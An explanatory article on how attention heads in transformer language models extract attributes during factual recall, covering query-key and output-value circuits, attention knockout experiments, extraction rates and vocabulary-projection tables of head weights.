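# How attention heads extract attributes in factual recall: query-key and output-value analysis

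## Attention heads, their two circuits and the factual recall task

Factual recall, in the study of language models, means completing a sentence with a fact that the sentence does not contain. A model that continues "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" must get the owner's name from its own weights. Such models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of positions and pass information between them through components called attention heads. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced the recall of such facts through two models and found that attention typically brings the answer to the position where the model makes its prediction. It also found that the weights of the heads involved often link subjects to their attributes. This was somewhat surprising because earlier work had placed factual knowledge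 mainly in the MLP layers.

### The task and the parts of the model

A fact in this literature consists of a subject, a relation and an attribute, as in (Beats Music, owned by, Apple). The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to produce the attribute as its next token. Models split text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, so the "attribute" is sometimes only the start of a name, such as "Wash" for Washington.

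Geva and colleagues drew their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of such triples, and kept only those that the model completed correctly. This left 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL (2019, 48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and 1,199 for GPT-J (2021, 28 layers, 6 billion parameters). Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, wrote their prompts by hand, put "Fact:" in front of each, and counted a prompt as correct if the attribute was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. Both studies therefore describe successful recall and were not designed to explain why a model gets a fact wrong.

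The model first looks up each token in the embedding matrix E, which has one row for each vocabulary token (about 50,000 rows in GPT-2 and GPT-J), each a vector of d numbers. Every position in the prompt then has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding and everything earlier layers have added.

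Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part consists of several heads, which move information between positions. The MLP part acts on each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix U to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Some models use the transpose of the embedding matrix E as U.

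In these models, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so the last subject token, "Music", is the only part of the name that can attend to the whole name. The model makes its prediction at the final position, "by". Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions, so what the model works out about Beats Music at the subject tokens can affect the prediction only if attention moves it to "by".

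### Where to attend and what to write

Take one head and ask what it adds to the residual stream at the final position. With vectors written as rows, so that matrices multiply from the right, the answer is

h = Σ_j α_j x_j W_V W_O

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j, after the normalisation step at the layer's input, and the sum runs over all positions up to the final one. The value matrix W_V compresses x_j from d numbers to the much smaller head dimension d_h, and the output matrix W_O expands the result back to d numbers. The attention weights α_j are positive and sum to 1. If a head at "by" gives "Music" a weight of 0.6 (an invented figure), the sum includes 0.6 times x_Music W_V W_O, and the weights on the other positions add up to 0.4.

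The weights come from a separate calculation with two more matrices, the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K:

α_j = softmax over j of ( x_N W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d_h )

where x_N is the vector at the final position. The head compares what is at "by" with what is at each earlier token, and a higher match gives a larger weight. (Models with rotary position encoding, GPT-J among them, insert a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ that depends on the distance between the two positions.)

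Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices only act in pairs. W_Q W_Kᵀ forms the QK circuit, which determines how strongly one position attends to another. W_V W_O forms the OV circuit, a single matrix W_OV that determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. (They use column vectors, so their products run in the opposite order. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give the row-vector version in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.) They argue for treating the two circuits separately with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every attention pattern, then again with those patterns frozen. In a model without MLP layers, and ignoring normalisation, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

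The separation limits what a head can do, as Elhage and colleagues saw in the weights of very small models. A head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". This is because the direction of the vector it writes depends only on "keep", and the word at the destination can only change the vector's size.

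The same restriction applies to facts. The prompts "Beats Music is owned by" and "Beats Music is headquartered in" both put the subject first, so the vector at "Music" is identical in both at every layer. A given head that attends to "Music" therefore writes the same vector in both cases, up to a scaling factor. The relation cannot make that head extract the owner in one prompt and the city in the other, but it can change how much the head attends to the subject and what other heads and later layers contribute. Some combination of these effects must select "Apple" over the other facts the model has learned about Beats Music. The restriction is weaker when the relation comes first, as in "The owner of Beats Music is", because the subject tokens can then attend to the relation, and their vectors can include some information about it.

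W_OV also has a much lower rank than its size suggests. According to the online *Model Selection Guide*, GPT-2 XL has a residual stream of 1,600 numbers and 25 heads per layer, which leaves each head a dimension of 64. Each head's W_OV is a 1,600 by 1,600 matrix with 2.56 million entries, but its rank is at most 64 because everything that passes through it is reduced to 64 numbers on the way. The limit is 80 in Pythia-2.8B, the model that Chughtai and colleagues mainly studied, which belongs to the research suite released with *Pythia* (2023). A head therefore reads from a small subspace of the residual stream and writes to another small subspace. Chughtai and colleagues connect this with their observation that individual heads tend to specialise in a category of attributes, such as sports or countries. A 64-dimensional space can still hold far more than 64 distinguishable answers, because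 the rank limits only the number of independent directions.

### Adding up the heads and projecting them to the vocabulary

Each head in an attention layer adds its own output to the residual stream, independently of the other heads in that layer. The usual description obscures this because it joins the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies that vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split the matrix into one block per head, so the product becomes a sum in which each term is one head's result multiplied by its own block.

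Since MLP layers add to the same stream, the final scores are, normalisation aside,

logits = ( embedding of "by" + Σ head outputs + Σ MLP outputs ) U

and U can multiply each term separately. This makes vocabulary projection possible. Multiply one head's output by U, and the result is a list of 50,000 scores showing which tokens that head promotes and which it suppresses. The entry for "Apple" is the head's direct logit attribution, its contribution to the answer that does not pass through any later component. A constant added to every score makes no difference to the softmax, so Chughtai and colleagues measure the attribute's score relative to the mean over the vocabulary.

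They also split each head's output by source token. The output is a sum over source positions, so each term α_j x_j W_OV U gives the part of the head's contribution that came from token j. This makes it possible to check whether a head's support for "Apple" comes from "Music" or from "owned". They use this split to sort heads into subject, relation and mixed heads. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, use the same sum over heads and source tokens for a different purpose, on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The algebra is not specific to older models.

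U is fitted to the residual stream after the last layer, so projecting intermediate vectors with it requires caution. Geva and colleagues also warn that these projections only approximate what the vectors encode, especially in early layers.

The other is layer normalisation. Before each attention and MLP layer, and once more before U, the model subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. (Llama models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.) Researchers can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring matrices. The divisor depends on the whole residual stream, so what a head adds to the score for "Apple" depends partly on what every other component has added. To handle this, researchers usually freeze the divisor at its value from the actual run.

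Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error this shortcut introduces. For every head in GPT-2 Small, they compared direct logit attribution with the true direct effect, which they obtained by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the normalisation. Over 1,000 sequences of ordinary text, the two differed by 49% of the average size of the effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%). They then fine-tuned the model to work with a fixed divisor, and the error fell to exactly zero, as it must when the divisor is fixed. Fine-tuning alone did not reduce the error, which was 58% in a control model that kept its normalisation. Making the same change to GPT-2 XL raised its prediction loss by only about 0.03, so the additive decomposition can be made exact for models of this kind with little loss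 in performance.

An error of half the effect is large, but it is an average over all heads and all kinds of text, and it may be smaller or larger for the few heads that matter on a recall prompt. The error also matters less for claims about the order of tokens in a head's projection, such as "Apple is this head's top token", because the frozen divisor is a single positive number and cannot change that order. Claims about the size of a head's contribution, such as "this head supplies a fifth of the score for Apple", do depend on the divisor's value and need to be checked with an actual intervention.

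### The three-step account

Geva and colleagues describe factual recall in three steps. First, MLPs in the early layers add information about the subject to the residual stream at the last subject token. Information about the relation then reaches the final position. Finally, in the upper layers, attention heads at the final position attend to the subject and write the matching attribute into the prediction. Geva and colleagues use the extraction rate to measure how often this last step happens.

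In the first of these steps, subject enrichment, the model builds up many attributes of the subject at the subject's last token before selecting the one that answers the prompt. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the attributes rate at that token rose to nearly 50% in the middle and upper layers. In GPT-2 XL, cancelling the early MLP layers cut this rate by about 88%, while cancelling attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

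To calculate the attributes rate, Geva and colleagues collected Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject and kept the less common tokens, about 1,100 per subject. They then projected the subject's representation to the vocabulary and measured the share of its top 50 tokens that were in that set. Averaging the raw embeddings of a name's tokens gave a rate of only 4% in GPT-2 XL, so most of the information must come from the layers. For Beats Music, one of the strongest MLP contributions at layer 20 promotes "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS", among others. The measure is loose, since a token can appear in an article about a company without being a fact about it. Geva and colleagues also zeroed ten consecutive MLP layers, which is a blunt intervention, though zeroing attention layers in the same way did much less damage.

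Newer models follow the same outline, but the first step is more complicated. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models the early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs at the last subject token. If that holds up, early MLPs enrich the subject in GPT-style models but not in all models.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked how much processing the subject needs before the model can answer. They took the subject's representation at some layer, fed it unchanged to all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the answer. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. That is early compared with the slow rise of the attributes rate in GPT-2 XL. The models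 and measures both differ, and an attribute may well be available to attention heads long before vocabulary projection can detect it.

The models typically needed several layers to recall a fact, often with gaps between them. In more than 80% of cases, the search also found a different, deeper set of layers that could replace the first. Hochman and colleagues could not tell whether the models use these alternatives when nobody intervenes.

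In a test that bears directly on the heads, the researchers gave later layers the finished representation of the subject, but replaced all activations at the subject's tokens in earlier layers with those from a different subject. If extraction used only the finished representation, the model should still have produced the answer. It failed to do so in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56% in Qwen. So in roughly half of cases, the prediction also depends on information that leaves the subject's tokens during enrichment, which does not fit a strict sequence of enrichment followed by extraction.

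## Measuring when attention brings the attribute to the final position

Geva and colleagues used two measurements to find the layers at which attention brings the answer to the final position. In attention knockout, they block the final position from attending to chosen tokens in chosen layers and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. This shows which connections the prediction depends on, but not what information passes along them, so they also measure the extraction rate. This is the share of prompts for which the answer is the top token when an attention layer's output at the final position is projected to the vocabulary.

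### Blocking attention to the subject

Every attention layer in these models already has a way to forbid attention. Before the softmax, the layer adds a mask to the match scores, with 0 for each pair of positions it allows and minus infinity for each pair it forbids. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so a forbidden position gets no weight. Normally the mask only keeps positions from attending to later ones, and knockout adds further forbidden pairs. To cut "by" off from "Music" at one layer, set

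M_(N,c) = −∞ in every head of that layer

where N is the final position and c is the position of "Music". The model's parameters and all its other connections stay the same. Researchers still use the technique in this form: *Back to the Question* (2026) applies it to layers 9 to 17 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text.

The softmax still has to produce weights that sum to 1, so the remaining weights grow. If B is the set of blocked positions, an open position j now gets

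α_j′ = α_j / (1 − Σ_(c in B) α_c)

at the first blocked layer. (In later layers the queries and keys may differ too.) A head that gave "Music" a weight of 0.6 will multiply all its other weights by 2.5. Knockout therefore does two things at once, removing one source of information and amplifying the others.

Blocking attention in a single layer may do little if neighbouring layers move the same information, so Geva and colleagues blocked it in a window of consecutive layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, a little under a fifth of each model. They moved the window through the model and recorded the relative change in the probability of the original prediction. In both models, blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle-upper layers cut this probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the non-subject tokens, which they treat as expressing the relation, cut it by 35% to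 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

This order fits the three-step account. A finer experiment in GPT-2 XL blocked attention to all but one subject token at a time. The probability typically fell by 50% to 100% when the last subject token was blocked, and usually changed little when it was not. This is good evidence that the last subject token is the one that matters, as one would expect if early layers collect the subject's attributes there.

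These drops grow with the width of the window, so the 60% figure is specific to removing connections across nine layers. Geva and colleagues tried widths from 1 to 21 layers and found the same two sites with almost every window. The exception was a single-layer window in GPT-2 XL, where blocking the relation had no visible effect, perhaps because several layers contribute to moving it.

### The first position

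Blocking attention to the first token of the prompt greatly harms the model's prediction, whatever that token is. In "Beats Music is owned by", the first token is part of the subject, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from losing information about the subject.

The likely reason is that many heads place much of their attention on the first position by default, a pattern called an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that the sink forms at the first token even if that token is an ordinary word, but that if training always put a special start token there, the sink depends on that token instead. The paper argues that the sink keeps a model from mixing too much information between positions. Suppose a head places 0.9 of its attention on the first token. Under the formula above, blocking that token multiplies the other weights by ten, so the head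 writes a large mixture of whatever else is in the prompt. Some of the fall in probability is then unrelated to missing facts.

Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment without blocking attention to the first position. The largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%, and the steady drop from blocking non-subject tokens in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The effects of blocking the subject and the relation still peaked at different layers, so the first-position bias changes how much the subject seems to matter but not the basic account. The 40% figure is the better estimate, though it may be slightly low because a one-token subject at the start of a prompt is never blocked in this version.

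Researchers have since changed the intervention to avoid this problem. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) leaves attention to the first and current tokens open and blocks attention to all other tokens, to keep the model working under reasonably normal conditions. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) set the unwanted weights to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights at that step unchanged. They tested Qwen3-8B on copying a name from earlier in the prompt, a simpler task than recalling a fact. Blocking attention to the name for eight layers at a time caused few or no failures in the first half of the model and many in the second half. This suggests that the late timing in Geva and colleagues' results is not a by-product of the inflated weights, although copying and recall may use different layers.

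### Knockout on newer models

The finding about the subject has held up well. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) ran knockout on three sizes of GPT-2, three variants of Llama 3 and two of Mistral, and adapted it to Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using standard attention. Their main comparison used 672 CounterFact prompts that all the compared models completed correctly. In every model, cutting the final position off from the subject in the late-intermediate layers hurt the prediction. Nearly all the transformers showed the first-position bias and the Mamba models did not, which fits the explanation that the bias comes from softmax attention.

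In two of the Mamba models, Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, blocking the final token's connection to itself in the last nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues have no explanation for this, but it shows that knocking out a connection can do more than remove information from the model.

The claim that the relation arrives before the subject has less support. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) studied XGLM (7.5 billion parameters), EuroLLM (9 billion) and mT5, an encoder-decoder model. The subject again mattered most in the later layers, but the non-subject tokens mattered throughout. Their effect peaked both early and late in EuroLLM and mT5, while in XGLM it was largest early on and continued to the end.

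Part of the trouble may be that "every token outside the subject" includes more than the relation. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) marked the relation words by hand. With a six-layer window in Llama-3.2-3B, blocking either the subject or the relation caused damage in layers 10 to 20. The two ranges overlap, so this result gives little support to a strict sequence either.

### Extraction events

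Knockout leaves open whether the information arriving from the subject is the answer or only something from which later layers work out the answer. To check, Geva and colleagues took the whole output of an attention layer at the final position, a_N^ℓ, and projected it to the vocabulary. Let p_N be the model's final probability distribution. Then

t* = the top token of p_N

t′ = the top token of a_N^ℓ U

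and an extraction event occurs at layer ℓ if t′ = t*. The same definition works for an MLP layer if its output replaces a_N^ℓ. The rate can describe one layer (the share of prompts with an event there) or the whole model (the share with an event in at least one layer).

By the second count, attention layers had an extraction event on 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for MLP layers. In both models, the attention events clustered in the upper layers, where blocking the subject does the most harm. This is the main evidence that attention, more than the MLPs, brings the attribute to the final position.

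Some of the MLP events repeat earlier attention events, because an MLP layer may just pass on what an attention layer has already written. For GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues report that an attention event came first in 17.4% of cases, and that another 10.2% had no attention event. These figures are probably shares of all prompts, because they add up to 27.6%, close to the MLP total of 31.3%. If so, the answer ranks first only in MLP outputs for about one prompt in ten.

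Geva and colleagues also combined the two methods, measuring extraction by attention while blocking parts of the prompt.

| What the final position could not attend to | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | What the row tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% | The normal rate |
| Subject tokens | 30.2% | 27.8% | Extraction without the subject |
| Non-subject tokens, including the final position | 31.5% | 45.6% | Extraction from the subject tokens alone |
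| Last subject token | 37.7% | 41.1% | Loss of the enriched representation |
| The final position itself | 39.4% | 46.7% | Loss of attention to itself |
| All but the last subject token and final position | 44.4% | 34.8% | Whether these two are enough |
| All but the final position | 32.9% | 24.8% | Extraction with no other token visible |
| All but the first position | 0% | 0% | Extraction from the first token alone |

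Blocking the subject cuts the rate by more than half in both models. In GPT-2 XL, leaving open only the last subject token and the final position gives a rate of 44.4%, clearly higher than leaving open the subject tokens alone. Geva and colleagues conclude that the critical information is centred at these two positions. The GPT-J results support this conclusion less well, since leaving open the same two positions gives only 34.8%, while leaving open the subject tokens without the final position gives 45.6%. Most of these blocks also remove the first position on at least some prompts, so small differences between rows mean little.

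The row for the final position shows that blocking its attention to itself cuts the extraction rate in GPT-2 XL to 39.4%, almost as far as blocking its attention to the last subject token. Yet Endy and colleagues found that the transformers they tested depend very little on this connection for the prediction. The final position still keeps its own vector through the residual stream when the connection is blocked. How can blocking it remove so many extraction events and do so little harm to the prediction?

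Some events are plausibly repeats, in which a later head attends to "by" and writes the answer again after earlier layers have already brought all or much of it there. The row in which only the final position stays open supports this explanation. If the block had covered every layer, nothing about Beats Music could have reached "by", and a rate of 32.9% would be close to impossible. So the block must have left earlier layers able to move information there.

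The number of layers involved also suggests repetition. In GPT-2 XL, an average of 2.15 attention layers per prompt had an event, or about 3.2 among prompts with at least one. Lu and colleagues avoid counting repeats by recording only the first layer at which the top token matches. By this measure, the attention part of layer 15 stands out in Llama-3.2-3B on English prompts, and it is in the middle of the range identified by knockout.

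Studies of other models mostly agree that attention extracts the attribute more than the MLPs do. *Unlocking the Future* (2024) measured extraction in Llama-2-7b-chat on a planning task with stacked blocks, and attention again scored higher than the MLPs. Fierro and colleagues found the same for English prompts, but in most other languages the MLPs of XGLM and EuroLLM often extracted the answer before any attention layer had done so. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several correct answers. At the last token, attention contributed most in the middle layers and the MLPs contributed most in the late ones. The paper suggests that attention brings over information about the subject, which late MLPs may use to promote the answers. That gives MLPs a larger role than the 2023 rates suggest.

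### Whether the answer was already there

Attention raises the answer's rank rather than just copying a token that already ranks first in the subject's representation. Geva and colleagues projected the subject representation onto the vocabulary at each extraction event and found that the answer's average rank was 999.5. The answer ranks first in the attention output by definition, so the layer moves it past about a thousand other tokens on average.

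This rules out simple copying of a top-ranked token, but it leaves other possibilities open. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a rank of 1,000 is still within the top 2%, and a few very bad cases can greatly worsen an average rank. More seriously, the subject's vector may hold the answer in a direction that U does not pick up, and the heads may only need to translate it into one that U does. A poor rank would then reflect the format of the information, not whether the model had finished retrieving it.

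The other control tests whether extraction needs the early layers' processing of the subject. Geva and colleagues took the subject's representation from layer 0 (the embeddings), 1, 5, 10 or 20 and fed it to the attention sublayer of every later layer. This lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%. Doing the same to the non-subject tokens had a weaker effect, so their representations seem to be ready at earlier layers. The first layer made a large difference for every kind of position. For example, the extraction rate was 0.05 with non-subject representations from the embeddings and 0.59 with those from layer 1.

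Extraction therefore depends on processing at the subject, but newer models may need less of it than this experiment suggests, given how early Hochman and colleagues found the subject's representation to be sufficient. Their test is also easier to pass, since the model can still answer correctly even if no attention layer has the right answer as its top token.

### Limits of the two measures

An extraction event requires the answer to be the layer's top token. A layer that ranks the answer "Apple" second therefore doesn't count, even though it raises the score for "Apple". Fierro and colleagues suspect that this strictness explains some of the variation they saw between languages. Attention may also have contributed to the answer in some of the 31.8% of GPT-2 XL prompts without an attention event.

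The error can also go the other way, because an extraction event does not prove that the layer affected the prediction. The ranking of tokens in a projection does not depend on the length of the projected vector, so a small output vector that ranks "Apple" first counts as much as a large one.

Both measures describe whole attention layers, so a match could come from one head that writes "Apple" or from several that each favour it a little, as in the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues. Knockout, at least, is easy to restrict to particular heads. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) applies the mask only in the heads that attend most to the tokens in question, though its purpose is to study how models use an empty reasoning block.

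The definition of an extraction event also covers wrong answers, because t* is whatever the model predicts, but the 2023 prompts included only those the model answered correctly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured the size of what attention carries from the subject to the last token in Llama 3 8B. The flow in the middle layers was strong for both correct answers and one kind of hallucinated answer, so a strong flow from the subject does not guarantee that the information it carries is true. The flow was weaker for another kind of hallucinated answer, which relied much less on the subject.

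The vocabulary projection is less of a worry here than for early layers, because most extraction events occur in the upper layers. Fierro and colleagues also checked the timing of these events without the projection. They took the final position's vector from a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and inserted it at the same layer of "The language spoken in Germany is". If the model then answers "Berlin", the vector held the relation but not yet an answer, whereas "Paris" means the vector already held the answer. For English, the switch from the first outcome to the second coincided with the peaks in the extraction rate. This is the best support for the measure so far, since it shows that the answer arrives at about the layers where the projection first reveals it.

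Knockout also has a limitation. Blocking "by" from attending to "Music" in the upper layers doesn't remove information that "by" or the words in between took from "Music" in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a connection is still critical if blocking it hurts the prediction. That seems right, but it only supports the positive findings. If blocking a connection doesn't hurt the prediction, the information may have taken another route.

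Such routes appear to be common. Hochman and colleagues identified the sets of layers that facts need at the subject. In 50.1% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B and 63.8% in Qwen3 8B, at least one of those layers also had to pass information to later positions. About 15% of the sets they found required this at the first layer, which they had not expected.

The words in between can also affect the model's answer without holding it. He et al. stopped every word in the prompt except the final position from attending to a name that Qwen3-8B had to copy. In two of five prompt templates, the final position's attention to the name then fell sharply in the late layers, and the model often failed. When they restored that attention to its original strength, nearly all the answers again referred to the right person.

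## Reading a head's output-value weights as a table from tokens to attributes

An extraction event shows that an attention layer as a whole wrote the answer on one prompt, but not whether any single head tends to turn that subject into that attribute. Researchers can look for such a tendency in the weights, without running the model. They multiply a head's matrix W_OV by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other, which gives a table with a score for every pair of tokens. A high score in the row for "iPod" and the column for "Apple" means that the head promotes "Apple" when it reads the embedding of "iPod". Geva and colleagues found such a match for 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J.

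### Building the table

Let e_s be the row of E that belongs to token s. If a head gives all its attention to a position that holds e_s, it writes e_s W_OV. Multiplying this by the unembedding matrix U gives one score for each token in the vocabulary:

m_s = e_s W_OV U

Doing the same for every token s and stacking the results as rows gives the whole table:

M = E W_OV U

The entry in row s and column t is e_s W_OV u_t, where u_t is column t of U. It measures how strongly the head promotes t when it attends to s.

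Take an invented model with three tokens, two dimensions and a head dimension of 1. Let the embeddings be

iPod = (2, 0), Apple = (1, 2), Paris = (0, −1)

and let U be the transpose of E. The head's value matrix W_V keeps the first number of a vector and drops the second. Its output matrix W_O puts the result in second place. When the head reads "iPod", it keeps the 2 and writes (0, 2). The score for "Apple" is the dot product of (0, 2) and (1, 2), which is 4. The other entries follow in the same way:

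| Token the head reads | Score for iPod | Score for Apple | Score for Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPod | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Apple | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table is asymmetric, since "iPod" promotes "Apple" but "Apple" does not promote "iPod". Every row is a multiple of (0, 2, −1) because only one number can pass through the head. In GPT-2 XL, 64 numbers can pass through each head, so the rows can differ much more, but each is still a weighted sum of the same 64 lists of scores.

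For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A single row takes only a few vector-matrix multiplications, so nobody has to compute the whole table. Elhage and colleagues derived the table for models that have attention layers but no MLP layers. In a one-layer model of this type, the head reads token embeddings directly, so the table describes exactly what it writes, apart from normalisation. Researchers still use the table in that setting, for example in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025). In GPT-2 XL, a head in layer 37 reads vectors that 36 earlier layers have changed, so the table is only an approximation.

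The formula needs W_O as well as W_V. *VISIT* (2023) compared projections of the heads' values with and without W_O and concluded that the values are in a different space from the vocabulary until W_O converts them.

### Variants of the formula

GPT-2 uses the transpose of E as U, so its table is E W_OV Eᵀ. Geva and colleagues (2023) print the product as Eᵀ W_OV E, but they define E with one row per token, so the matrices can't be multiplied in that order. In GPT-2 XL, Eᵀ would have about 50,000 columns, while W_OV has only 1,600 rows. They probably took the order from *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022), whose method they used. That paper defines E with one column per token, which makes the order correct there.

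Dar and colleagues also gave an argument for using the table in deep models. Suppose U′ is a matrix that undoes U, so that U U′ is the identity. Any vector x that the head reads then equals (x U) U′, and the vocabulary scores of what the head writes are

x W_OV U = (x U) (U′ W_OV U)

The matrix on the right maps the vocabulary scores of the head's input to the vocabulary scores of its output. This holds for any x, including an enriched subject representation. But people look at only the top few of 50,000 scores, and with an exact inverse those few represent the vector poorly. Dar and colleagues therefore replaced U′ with the transpose of U, which worked reasonably well in GPT-2 Medium. With tied embeddings that transpose is E, which gives the same table as before. The replacement makes the equation above inexact, so the table is strictly correct only for raw embeddings.

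When a model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the choice of matrix on the right matters. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, use the unembedding matrix U there because it produces the model's scores. For most models, they also pass the embeddings through the first MLP layer, with its preceding normalisation, before multiplying by W_OV. They skip this step for first-layer heads, which act before that MLP, and for Llama-3.1 70B, where the results were better without it. The step brings the table's inputs closer to what later heads receive, and it makes sense given how much the first layer alone raised the extraction rate in Geva and colleagues' patching experiment.

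The basic formula leaves out normalisation. Dar and colleagues justify this by saying that normalisation changes a vector's size but not its direction. That is true of the division, but normalisation also applies learned weights, which can change the order of tokens in a row unless researchers fold them into the neighbouring matrices. Researchers can also apply the final normalisation to the rows of E W_OV before multiplying by U.

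The formula also leaves out biases. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so a bias on its values adds the same vector whichever tokens it attends to. This vector raises the scores of the same tokens in every row, regardless of the subject.

### Looking up subjects and their attributes

For each extraction event, Geva and colleagues looked up the table rows for the subject's tokens and checked whether the attribute was among the ten highest entries in any of them. The matches in GPT-2 XL came from 150 of its 1,200 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Three of their examples show how varied these matches are:

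| Head | Subject | Token in the table | Some of its top entries | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 37, head 3 | iPod Classic | iPod | Macintosh, iPod, Mac, Apple, MacBook | Apple |
| Layer 33, head 13 | Barry Zito | ito | Baseball, MLB, Bethesda, RPGs, pitcher | pitcher |
| Layer 44, head 16 | Philippus van Limborch | van | Dutch, Netherlands, Amsterdam, Holland | Amsterdam |

The first looks like a stored fact about a product. The third is closer to a guess based on the form of a name, since the same row would also promote "Amsterdam" for Ludwig van Beethoven, who was born in Bonn.

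How many matches would there be by chance? Geva and colleagues report no baseline, but a rough one is easy to work out. Ten random tokens out of 50,000 have a 1 in 5,000 chance of including the attribute. A subject of three tokens and a layer of 25 heads give 75 rows to search, so about 1.5% of events would match by luck. This is far below 30.2%. (It assumes that they searched only the layer where the event occurred, which seems likely. Searching all 1,200 heads would raise the figure to about half.)

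Random tokens are too easy a comparison, though. Many prompts ask for a country, a city or a language, so a head that promotes "London" and "Canada" in most of its rows would match many subjects without linking any subject to its own attribute. A better test would pair each subject with the attribute of another subject from the same relation, then count the matches again. Without this test, the 30.2% shows that heads' weights often favour the right answer, but not how often they favour it over other answers of the same type.

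A match also doesn't show that the head helped extract the attribute on a particular prompt. The head may not have attended to the subject, and another head in the layer may have written the answer.

### "Knowledge hubs" and the strongest entries

Seven heads in GPT-2 XL each extracted the attribute for at least 10% of the prompts. Geva and colleagues looked at the largest entries in these heads' tables, whatever the subject, and found hundreds of factual associations across various relations. They call these heads "knowledge hubs".

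In head 20 of layer 36, "Korea" promotes "Seoul" and "Israel" promotes "Hebrew". In head 25 of layer 43, "Blackhawks" promotes "Chicago", while "Finland" and "Finnish" promote each other. Head 9 of layer 31 links parts of names to nationalities, such as "oglu" to "Turkish". These heads seem to specialise in a broad subject area, here geography and nationality, rather than a single relation. A head that links one country to its capital and another to its language cannot be the part of the model that determines which of the two a prompt is about. Some of the strong entries are not true, and are better described as associations than as facts. Head 20 of layer 36 also links "Vietnamese" to "Thai", and head 9 of layer 31 links "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish".

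Elhelo and Geva raise two objections to judging a head by its largest entries. The entries may all come from a handful of source tokens, and tokens with long embedding vectors have an advantage. The toy model would illustrate the second problem if the embedding of "Paris" were (5, 3). The head would still write (0, 2) when it reads "iPod", but the score for "Paris" would be 6, ahead of the 4 for "Apple". "Paris" would score higher only because its vector is longer, even though "Apple" points much closer to the direction the head writes.

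The length of a source token's vector multiplies every entry in a row by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking within that row. It affects the choice of "hub" examples but not the 30.2% result. The length of a target token's vector affects both. The model's actual scores depend on the target vector's length in the same way, so this effect doesn't misrepresent what the head promotes, but it means that some tokens can rank high in many rows for reasons unrelated to the subject.

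To choose source tokens more fairly, Elhelo and Geva measure how much the head amplifies each one:

σ_s = ‖e_s W_OV‖ / ‖e_s‖

The length of e_s does not affect this ratio. They take the 30 tokens with the highest ratio, list the top five entries in each of their rows, and ask the language model GPT-4o to describe any pattern. In GPT-2 XL, of all the mappings that were either chosen this way or among the largest entries in the table, only about 1% on average were in both sets. A description of what a head does can therefore depend heavily on which entries a researcher examines.

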